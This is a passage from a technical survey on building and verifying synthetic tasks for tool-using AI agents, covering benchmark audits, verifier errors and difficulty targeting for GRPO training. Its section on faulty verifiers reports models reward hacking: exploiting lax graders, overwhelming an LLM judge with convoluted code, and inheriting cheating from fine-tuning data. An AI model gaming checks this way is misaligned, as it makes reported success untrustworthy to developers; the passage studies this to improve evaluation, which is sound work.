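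This step selects for variety, not difficulty. The sequences are harder than the originals mainly because TASTE samples longer ones, with up to 15 calls. The average reference solution grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4 for the airline and from 4.8 to 10.7 for the shop.

A model invents a customer with a reason for making each tool call in order, then creates the database records those calls need. An agent given partial hints checks that the task can be solved. At this stage the customer is cooperative and the instructions are clear.

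Gemini 3 Pro then makes the task harder without changing the correct calls. It looks for ways to confuse the agent about each change to the database, adds similar-looking records as distractors, and rewrites the customer's instructions. If the result still fails its checks after several tries, TASTE uses a milder version or keeps the original.

One airline task has an easy and a hard version, and the agent should make the same ten tool calls in both. A customer called Liam Cohen has a delayed flight to New York. In the easy version, he gives the reservation number, asks to move the flight to June 5 and offers a card that is in his profile. He later asks for the $50 compensation he is due. In the hard version, he has two bookings to the New York area and tells the agent to find the reservation itself. He insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, says he is a Platinum member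 when he is Gold, and demands $150 because three people were delayed.

### What happened to the scores

Keren and colleagues compared their tasks with a corrected version of τ²-Bench. These are the percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt when Gemini 3 Flash plays the customer, with the original score first:

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |
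| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |

According to the paper's summary, Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but that range mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the chance of solving an airline task three times out of three, for which the original score was 0.68. On single attempts, across both models that played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash still fell sharply, from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61.

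The new tasks separate the agents better in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on the original airline tasks but are 30 points apart on the new ones. The ranking is less reliable than such gaps suggest, because it can change with the model that plays the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 49% to 34% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, but lost by 56% to 34% when GPT-5.2 played the customer.

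Longer tasks could explain much of the fall in the airline score but only a small part of the fall in the shop score. The shortest successful attempts at the shop tasks grew from an average of 6.6 calls to 9.2. If every call carried the same risk of failure, that would lower Gemini 3 Flash's score with the GPT-5.2 customer from 87% to about 82%, but the actual score was 55%. The airline attempts grew much more, from 4.7 calls to 10.6, which would lower the score from 82% to about 64%, and the actual score was 56%.

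A more direct test compared easy and hard versions of the same airline and shop tasks, with both versions needing the same tool calls. Success was 36–55% lower on the hard versions when Gemini wrote them and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did, so Keren and colleagues chose Gemini. Choosing the model whose tasks lower scores most could also favour unfair tasks, although the team examined the 15 tasks that no agent solved and found all of them valid.

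TASTE's hardening also works on tasks that don't involve a customer. In AppWorld, where agents write code to use apps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 86% of TASTE's easy versions and 56% of its hard ones, while DeepSeek 3.1 fell from 84% to 54%. These drops show only that the hard versions are harder than TASTE's own starting point. DeepSeek 3.1 solved 42% of a small sample of AppWorld's original tasks, so for that agent even TASTE's hard versions were easier than the tasks people had written.

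Each trick in the airline task is plausible on its own. Customers do forget which card is on file, and some exaggerate their status. Liam Cohen does all of this in one conversation, which makes it a good test of how an agent handles a difficult customer, but it is probably not representative of an airline's calls.

Choosing the tools first causes a different kind of artificiality. In one shop sequence, the function that lists product categories appears three times. In the easy version, the customer asks for the list, asks again in case something was missed, and asks a third time after supposedly closing it by accident. Real customers might occasionally do this, but the model generated these reasons to fit a sequence that was already fixed. The extra requests may not even make the task harder, because listing categories doesn't change the database and an agent that skips the repeats can still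 pass.

Calls that change data are a better source of difficulty. Across the airline and shop tasks, agents scored 16 to 31 points lower on tasks with a high proportion of such calls than on tasks with a low one. The gap between long and short tasks was 13 to 20 points across all three settings. A builder could therefore replace the third request for product categories with another return or a change of address, which an agent can get wrong and a verifier can check. Trying a different mix of calls costs little, at about $2.50 per task plus $10 per setting for sampling and selection.

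## Checking that a task can be solved and is graded correctly

A hard task is useful only if an agent can complete it and the verifier detects when it has. In the usual check, which Szot and colleagues use, the verifier must reject the untouched database and accept the one that the reference solution leaves. This catches verifiers that reward doing nothing, verifiers that nothing can satisfy, and impossible tasks, such as buying a red mug from a shop that has none. A program can run both halves of the check in moments, so there is little reason to skip it.

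### Bad verifiers that pass

The test covers only two final databases, but agents can produce many others. The three verifiers below all pass the test for the task "buy a red mug", whose reference solution orders the mug directly. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

| What the verifier accepts | Untouched database | Reference solution | Agent buys a blue mug | Agent buys the red mug through the shopping cart |
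|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new order for a mug | Reject | Accept | **Accept** | Accept |
| Only the exact database the solution left | Reject | Accept | Reject | **Reject** |
| A new order for a red mug | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |

The first verifier is lax. The second is too strict because it rejects an agent that gets the customer the right mug by using the cart. Using the cart leaves an empty cart record, so the agent's database differs from the solution's.

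The verifier and the solution can also contain the same mistake. Suppose the customer wants two red mugs and the shop sells them in packs of two. A model that overlooks the pack size might write a verifier that requires a quantity of two and a solution that orders two packs. The task passes both checks, and an agent that correctly orders one pack fails. Szot and colleagues' pipeline is vulnerable to this because one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes everything. It writes the verifier from the instruction, then writes the data and the solution with access to the verifier. If the verifier doesn't match the instruction, the solution is likely to have the same error.

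A bug in a tool can go unnoticed in the same way, since the solution runs on the same tools as the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions and found seven defects. In one of them, a tool in τ²-Bench's telephone company adds mobile data to a suspended line. On test cases built around this defect, the benchmark accepted every such top-up and failed a repaired version of the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the bug, so rerunning them would not reveal it.

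Builders can extend the test by adding attempts with known verdicts. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for agent environments, starts from the correct actions and alters them in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. In the mug task, swapping red for blue should turn a pass into a failure, while looking at an extra product should not affect the verdict. These attempts would expose the lax verifier in the table, but they catch only the mistakes the builder thought of.

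### Attempts, reviewers and samples

Letting agents try the task can reveal mistakes that nobody thought of. A success shows, for example, that the search function returns the mug, which the reference solution may never have checked. Different agents take different routes, which helps expose a verifier that is too strict. CuES also has a second agent redo each task.

A successful attempt proves that a task can be solved only if the verifier is right. Suppose a verifier has a 3% chance of wrongly accepting each failed attempt, independently, and the builder keeps any task for which it accepts at least one of six attempts. The builder then has a 1 − 0.97⁶ chance, or about 17%, of keeping an impossible task. Allowing more attempts makes the builder more likely to keep solvable tasks, but also more likely to keep impossible ones.

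A second model can review the attempts, but it may accept ones that failed. ARE tested two verifiers on 450 attempts that people had labelled. A language model that received the agent's actions and the grading criteria agreed with 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. ARE's own verifier applies fixed rules and uses a model only for the softer judgements. It agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded.

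Vaghasiya and colleagues divided the work similarly in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Code checks the facts. A model judges only matters such as the wording of a reply, and it can't overrule the code. The verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, the grading was too strict, which is the safer kind of error for training.

People can inspect a sample of tasks to estimate how many faults remain. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) generated 1,076 tasks that test whether an agent knows when it needs a tool. A model first judged each task on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request was realistic, and GPT-5 attempted the tasks that passed. Three people then inspected the descriptions, labels and tool dependencies of 141 tasks and agreed with them in 136 cases.

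Five disagreements in 141 give a rate of 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 8%. The full set could therefore contain 16 to 86 faulty tasks, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Even a sample with no faulty tasks would leave some doubt, because if 3% of tasks are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 5% of the time.

### Five gates for 341 tasks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, combine several of these checks. This successor to Agent World Model makes tasks for agents that use a simulated personal computer with websites, MCP tools and local files. A coding agent running the open model GLM-5.2 writes each task, its verifier, a grading guide and a hint. Six agents then attempt it, three of them with the hint. They come from 18 combinations of three open models and six harnesses. A task must pass five gates:

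- The verifier rejects the untouched computer.
- The verifier, a language model that reads the record, and an agent that inspects the computer give the same verdict on all six attempts.
- At least one of the six attempts succeeds, and every successful one uses all the interfaces the task was meant to need.
- At least one of the three attempts without the hint fails.
- The inspecting agent keeps its verdict on an attempt after hearing that the opposite is true.

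The last gate exists because language models tend to agree with whatever people tell them, and an inspector that changes its judgment without new evidence is a poor guide for correcting a verifier. However, an inspector that gives the same wrong judgment each time still passes this gate.

In one accepted task, a technician has to order surge protectors for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent compares an inventory, a parts list and a PDF, and writes a ranked shortlist. Two products match on every listed specification, so the agent has to look at the photos to find the white one with a digital display. It then adds that one to the cart, writes a note and messages a colleague. Four scripts check the results, and all four fail when run before the agent starts. No agent succeeded without the hint, and one of three succeeded with it.

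Across all the accepted tasks, agents succeeded in 21.3% of attempts without the hint and 45.6% with it. Wang and colleagues label 68 tasks medium, meaning that two of the three attempts without the hint succeeded, and 273 hard, meaning that at most one did. If the rates describe the attempts that decided acceptance, about 218 attempts without the hint succeeded. The medium tasks account for 136 of these, so the other 82 or so each came from a different hard task. Agents solved the remaining 191 or so tasks, more than half the set, only with a hint, so the gates show that those tasks can be solved with some help.

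This checking takes a lot of computation. An accepted task went through 2.5 rounds of revision on average, and the generating agent read 69.8 million tokens (word fragments) and wrote 1.1 million per task. For 341 tasks, that comes to about 24 billion tokens read, not counting attempts to solve them. One attempt by GLM-5.2 reads another 4.1 million. Even so, only 53% of candidates were accepted.

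The check on the untouched computer led to 0.05 revisions per task, compared with 1.09 for disagreements between the judges and 1.16 for the lack of any successful attempt. A builder who ran only the first check would have missed nearly all of these problems.

Wang and colleagues also made training data with one gate removed at a time and trained a small model on each version. With all five gates, the model averaged 31.9% on four benchmarks. Without the gate for agreement between the judges, it averaged 22.6%, about the same as before training. Removing the check on the untouched computer lowered the average to 24.1%, a surprisingly large effect for a gate that rarely led to a revision. Some individual scores rose when a gate was missing, so the experiment supports having the gates but isn't a reliable way to rank them.

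GLM-5.2 plays both the generator and the inspecting agent, so both could misread a task in the same way. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judge 100 attempts. Each model agreed with the verifiers on 92% of them. No people took part in that comparison.

### Why the hard tasks include so many broken ones

Builders who want difficult tasks tend to keep the ones an agent fails, which raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are broken, so that no attempt at them can pass, and that the agent solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. It fails 95 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones, so 34% of the 145 tasks kept are broken, compared with 5% of the candidates.

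If b is the share of broken candidates and s is the agent's success rate on sound ones, the broken share of the failures is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)).

Better agents make it worse:

| Sound tasks the agent solves | Sound tasks it fails | Broken tasks it fails | Broken share of the "hard" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
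| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

Giving the agent more attempts and keeping only the tasks it never solves has the same effect. If it made three independent attempts at each task, with a 90% chance of solving a sound one each time, about one sound task would remain alongside the 50 broken ones. In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks, so more sound tasks would remain, but a task the agent never solves is still suspect.

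The best-known real case of flawed grading comes from coding. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the share of its public tasks that frontier models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were too broken to solve, that rise would increase the broken tasks' share of failures from about 7% to 25%. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro as well.

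Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, many after users reported problems. Afterwards, no task was left unsolved, and the largest gain for any agent was 12.1%. Nine of the 28 had broken because an external dependency changed after the benchmark was built, so a task that passes every check today may need checking again in a few months.

Agents that operate a computer by screen and mouse face the same problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Graders had wrongly rejected a success in 10.7% of them, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. One task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The rate ranged from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench.

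An audit of failed attempts can't reveal a lax verifier, because the verifier's mistakes are attempts it wrongly passed. Keeping only tasks that at least one agent passes also favours lax verifiers. If the requested mug is out of stock but the verifier accepts any mug, and only one agent buys a different mug, the task looks possible but hard. Builders therefore need to read some of the successful attempts on hard tasks, especially when only one attempt out of many succeeded.

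GPT-6 Astra failed all eight attempts at nine of the 33 validation tasks (27.3%) in Agent World Model in the Wild. Weaker open models had passed all nine during the checks, though perhaps sometimes only with a hint. These tasks may simply be hard, but a person should inspect them first.

### Faults in the τ-bench family

The airline tasks in τ-bench show how much faulty grading can distort a comparison. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study done for Amazon, reviewed every airline and shop task and estimated that errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. It also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions left out a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use.

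Some reference solutions broke the benchmark's rules. One had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Some verifiers were too strict. One accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones, although the rules allow both.

The team corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

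| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. Clearer instructions may also have made the tasks easier, so the gains may not all come from better grading. But a developer who chose a model by its original airline score would have passed over the one that did best on the corrected tasks.

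The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the 13 agents on that page score between 21% and 59%. On the remaining 26 tasks, scores range from 32% to 83%, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

τ-bench came out in June 2024, and τ²-Bench reused its airline and shop tasks a year later with the errors still in them. Sierra, which maintains both, released τ³-Bench with corrections in March 2026. Its announcement credits Amazon's audit, along with contributions from Anthropic and others, for many of them.

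Vaghasiya and colleagues audited four benchmarks in 2026 and found wrong verdicts in 9.8% of τ²-Bench's shop tasks, 13.5% of MCP-Atlas, 20.0% of BFCL and 30.5% of LiveMCPBench. Of the 11 wrong verdicts in τ²-Bench, eight rejected a successful attempt and three accepted a failed one. LiveMCPBench has a model write new grading criteria for each run. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 runs of the same setup, though part of that range came from variation in the agent's own attempts.

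A benchmark with a sound verifier can still misgrade attempts if the verifier doesn't run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this problem in τ-bench results on the HAL leaderboard. τ-bench grades an attempt only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer signals that it is over. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, so only 51% of its attempts received a grade, and the rest counted as failures. This agent trailed one built for the benchmark by 13 points on tasks that use the database.

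When Liu graded the missing attempts, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Most of that gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, where any agent that leaves the data unchanged passes. On tasks that require changing the data, the score rose less, from 28% to 33%. The correction counted some real successes that the grader had missed, but it also passed some attempts under a lax rule.

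Liu's audit also shows that a model trained to imitate HAL's records of τ-bench airline attempts would partly be copying the grader's tool calls. To find the correct final database, τ-bench runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and HAL stored those calls as if the agent had made them. These calls appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, but the record shows the complete correct sequence.

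### What agents learn from a faulty verifier

When a verifier grades a task incorrectly during training, the agent receives the wrong reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concludes that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the agent can cause on purpose can ruin it.

For random errors, the arithmetic is simple. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a failed attempt and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a successful one. The average difference in reward between success and failure shrinks from 1 to

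J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a verifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, a success receives an average reward of 0.8 and a failure 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. The agent still learns, but more slowly. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Flipping hurt other models much more, and one collapsed when 30% were flipped.

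The lax mug verifier makes a different kind of error: it accepts a blue mug every time, so an agent that orders the first mug it finds earns the full reward with less work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can find such an error without seeing the verifier's code, because repeated rewards are enough. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it.

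A strict verifier does less damage but can give the agent odd habits. If it rejects every purchase made through the cart, training discourages the agent from using carts, even in real shops where the cart is the only way to buy. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured the effect of verifier errors by training tool-using agents, but two papers report such errors in their own training runs. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls. The code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading, which then accepted failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

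*PROBE* (2026) trained a model to act as an auditor that gets other agents to break their written rules. Part of the auditor's reward came from a second language model, the judge, which flagged violations. When people checked a sample of its flags, they confirmed only 24%. During reinforcement learning, the auditor became better at producing conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. The number of times the judge flagged an agent for changing data without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a separate check written in code confirmed none of them.

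Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on such tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first imitated recorded solutions to coding tasks, and 1.2% of those solutions contained cheating. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting solutions that had truly solved the task, rather than those the verifier had accepted, removed the inherited cheating.

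## Generating tasks for a target success rate

A sound task with a correct verifier can still be useless for training. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail leaves the model unchanged, even though the developer paid to run them.

This happens often. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix software bugs, with eight attempts per task. In the ordinary training run of its 14-billion-parameter model, only about 26 of the 64 groups of attempts in each batch were mixed, meaning that some attempts passed and others failed. A trainer can discard the other groups and try more tasks, but that takes more attempts. In *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026), which used mathematics problems, the model had to write 8,256 answers to supply the 3,840 used in training.

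The alternative is to give the agent tasks that it solves sometimes but not always. This idea is older than language-model agents. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a 2018 paper on it by Florensa and colleagues. Recent versions train a language model to write such tasks and adjust them as the agent improves.

### Why aim for half?

Suppose the agent passes a task with probability p. Its reward r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the average reward is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average, and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

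Var(r) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the agent always passes or always fails.

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects the variance to learning. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt changes the model in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. *GenEnv* assumes that the rest of the calculation has roughly the same size for passes and failures. The expected squared size of the change is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so a task with a 50% pass rate changes the model most.

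GRPO flattens this peak because it divides by the standard deviation. As Sha and colleagues show, the squared scores in a mixed group always add up to the same total, whether one attempt in eight passed or four did. What matters most is then how often a group is mixed. All eight attempts pass with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which leaves

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Variance | Variance as a share of its maximum | Groups of eight that are mixed |
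|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 99% |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 84% | 94% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 64% | 83% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 57% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 19% | 34% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 8% |

A builder who uses GRPO therefore doesn't have to hit 50% exactly. *DRIFT* (2026) treats pass rates from 20% to 80% as medium difficulty, because at least 83% of groups in that range are mixed. More attempts also help with hard tasks. At a 5% pass rate, making 16 attempts instead of eight would raise the share of mixed groups from 34% to 56%, but would take twice the compute.

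The pass rate still has some effect within that range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks, but this is not enough to cancel the peak at a 50% pass rate. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the size of an update varies with √(p(1 − p)). At a 10% pass rate, the update is 60% of its maximum size, compared with 36% if it varied with p(1 − p).

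Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence that aiming for a 50% success rate helps agents that work over many steps. When only one or two of eight attempts passed, they replayed the beginning of a successful attempt and let the agent continue from there. When six or seven passed, they replayed the beginning of a failed one. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary run's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268. Part of the speedup came from not having to generate the replayed steps. They caution that a 50% success rate gives the strongest reward signal but isn't necessarily the best difficulty for a whole course of training.

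Faster training does not always produce a better model. Sha and colleagues had a smaller model try each mathematics problem 16 times and used the results to pick problems likely to produce mixed groups. Across 16 training runs, this more than halved the share of unmixed groups in the first ten steps, compared with the same method without the smaller model's results, but final accuracy was about the same.

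### How GenEnv trains a task writer

GenEnv, published in December 2025, generates new tasks instead of choosing among old ones. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. One copy is the agent, and the other writes whole tasks for it, including the request, the tool descriptions and the means of grading the answer. Guo and colleagues call the second copy an environment simulator, but it doesn't answer tool calls as the simulator in SynthTools does.

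Each round of training, or epoch, has five steps:

1. **Writing.** The writer produces a batch of n tasks, often several variations on one existing task.
2. **Attempting.** The agent tries them. A tool call earns 1 if it matches the expected call exactly and 0 if it doesn't. A free-text answer earns a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the expected answer.
3. **Scoring the writer.** If the agent succeeds on k of the n tasks, the success rate is p̂ = k/n. The writer's reward is exp(−β(p̂ − α)²), where α is the target, set to 0.5. The reward is 1 when the agent succeeds on exactly half the tasks and falls off on both sides.
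4. **Updating the agent.** The agent learns from its rewards through GRPO.
5. **Updating the writer.** The writer learns by reward-weighted regression, which is supervised fine-tuning on its own tasks with the better-rewarded ones counting for more. A task with reward R gets a weight proportional to exp(λR), with λ set to 1.

Before the last step, GenEnv drops every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target, so that brief swings don't change the writer too much. It also penalises the writer for drifting far from the original model.

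Two pools of data grow over the ten epochs. The agent's pool starts with the original training tasks and gains new, well-formed attempts that the checker can process. The agent keeps drawing on this pool, which should help it retain what it learned earlier. Each entry in the writer's pool contains the context the writer received, the task it wrote, and the task's weight.

The bell-shaped reward probably matters less than the filter. Since R lies between 0 and 1, no task can count more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another. The paper's list of settings omits β, which controls how steeply the reward falls. If β were 10, a batch at the edge of the filter would still get 91% of the weight of a perfect one. Unless β is very large, the writer is mostly learning to imitate any of its own batches with a success rate between 40% and 60%.

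### The benchmark scores

These are the scores, in percent, of Qwen2.5-7B before any of this training and after training with GenEnv:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household jobs described in text | 14.2 | 54.5 | 40.3 |
| BFCL | Function calls with long inputs | 7.0 | 41.8 | 34.8 |
| API-Bank | Calls to common APIs | 61.6 | 79.1 | 17.5 |
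| Bamboogle | Questions that combine several facts | 68.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Travel plans with constraints | 14.3 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | | 33.0 | 53.6 | 20.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of the total gain comes from ALFWorld and BFCL. Guo and colleagues split ALFWorld's tasks into single steps and treated each turn in BFCL independently, so an agent's earlier mistakes did not carry over. Choosing the right next step 54.5% of the time is much easier than finding a mug, washing it and putting it on the desk. The scores show that GenEnv improved individual decisions, but they are weak evidence about tasks of many steps.

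GenEnv also has a higher average than much larger models, including Llama 3.1 405B (47.9%) and Qwen 2.5 72B (48.8%), but those models were not trained on GenEnv's tasks. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 5.5% on BFCL, below even the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the scores probably reflect how well each model follows the expected answer format as well as its ability.

The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the generated tasks and how much from reinforcement learning in general, since a model trained with GRPO on the original tasks alone would presumably have improved too. The comparisons between different sources of tasks are more useful for separating the two effects.

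### Is the difficulty target responsible?

Guo and colleagues compared GenEnv with a version in which the writer produces new tasks every epoch but is never updated. GenEnv scored 0.458 on BFCL validation, which they report as 12.3% higher than that version. If the difference is relative, the other version scored about 0.41.

This is the fairest of their comparisons, since both versions supply fresh tasks throughout training. But the writer may have learned to produce fewer broken tasks as well as tasks of the right difficulty, and fewer broken tasks would help the agent at any level of difficulty. The agent usually fails a task whose expected answer is wrong, so a batch full of such tasks has a low success rate. The filter drops that batch, and the writer trains on the rest.

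In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote variations of the 544 original training examples in advance. A model trained on the resulting set of 1,777 examples scored 0.438. Guo and colleagues conclude that GenEnv does better with 3.3 times less data, but they count only its 544 starting examples, not the tasks it wrote during training. The version with the untrained writer made four variations per example in each epoch. If GenEnv did the same for all 544 examples over ten epochs, it wrote 21,760 tasks, about 12 times the number of examples in Gemini's set.

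The result still suggests that a small task-writing model can replace a much stronger one if it keeps producing new tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent needed less data. A third comparison, which used task variations the small model wrote in advance, is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues trained that agent with a different algorithm, PPO.

Two later projects show more clearly how much the target adds. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) also trained a writer and an agent from the same small model. The agent tries each candidate task eight times. The writer gets the full difficulty reward if between 25% and 75% of the tries succeed, and less outside that range. It earns 0.58 for one success and 0.11 for eight. If every try fails, it earns nothing, because the task may be impossible.

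The wide band allows for chance. An agent with a true pass rate of 50% will succeed on two to six of eight tries 93% of the time. Its measured pass rate will fall between 40% and 60% only if it succeeds exactly four times, which happens 27% of the time. With eight tries, a filter as narrow as GenEnv's would therefore usually reject a suitable task.

Tool-R0 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average over five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.8%. Acikgoz and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

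| Version | Average score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.84 | |
| Difficulty band with a hard cutoff | 44.10 | 3.74 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.54 | 4.30 |
| Writer that never learns | 41.65 | 6.19 |

The difficulty reward therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain. A hard cutoff lost most of that benefit, perhaps because when a writer misses the band, the reward doesn't indicate how close it came. The tasks are short, with one or two expected calls and no database, and the benchmarks compare the calls with expected ones instead of running them. Acikgoz and colleagues found that smaller models usually peaked around the third round of training.

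*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used pass rates to decide how to rewrite tasks for command-line agents. Every method in the comparison supplied the same number of checked training tasks, 100. Training on the *Envs-FORGE* tasks raised Qwen 3.5 35B's score from 40.0% to 49.2% on one benchmark and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The best fixed-recipe method scored 2.4 and 2.1 points lower, so targeting the pass rate added about a quarter of the gain on the first benchmark and a third on the second.

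An outside comparison that includes GenEnv was less favourable. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt ALFWorld tasks from different sources, write tips based on its attempts, and use them on new tasks. It solved 61.7% of the new tasks without tips, 62.4% with tips from the original tasks and 62.6% with tips from GenEnv's tasks. Tips from EnvHarness, which adapts existing tasks to the agent's weaknesses, raised the score to 68.3%. But the agent's weights never changed, whereas GenEnv's target success rate comes from an argument about reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that GenEnv's tasks aren't better practice for every way of learning, and it doesn't test how well they work with GRPO.

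### Did the writer learn to hit the target?

At the start of GenEnv's training, the agent succeeded on 13.8% of the generated tasks. The rate then rose and stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the task generator learned to match the tasks' difficulty to the agent's ability.

The filter makes that explanation puzzling. Suppose the writer makes four variations at a time and the agent succeeds on each with probability 13.8%. The only success rate within 0.1 of the target is two out of four, which happens 8.5% of the time, so the filter would discard more than nine batches in ten. If p̂ were instead computed over a batch of 64 tasks, the agent would have to solve at least 26 but would solve only about nine on average. Almost no batch would pass, and the writer would have nothing to learn from until the agent had improved on its own.

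The agent was improving, so the success rate would probably have risen even if the writer had learned nothing. There is also some doubt about what the filter does. The documentation for Gen-Verse's *GenEnv* repository describes the 0.1 setting as removing the top and bottom 10% of prompts, a rule that would keep most early batches however far they were from the target.

Guo and colleagues also report that the tasks became harder, based on the agent's responses growing from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch. Harder tasks can require longer answers, but reinforcement learning can also make a model wordier on the same tasks. Since the agent began well below the target success rate, the writer's reward was at first higher for easier tasks. A more direct test would be to give the original, untrained agent tasks from the first and sixth epochs. If the later tasks were harder, it would solve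 fewer of them.

A more basic problem is that GenEnv measures success over a batch of different tasks. The p(1 − p) argument concerns repeated attempts at one task, or at tasks of similar difficulty. Consider two batches of eight tasks:

- The agent has a 50% chance on each task. Its expected success rate is 50%, and with eight attempts per task, 99% of the groups will be mixed.
- The agent always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other four. Its success rate is exactly 50%, and none of the groups will be mixed.

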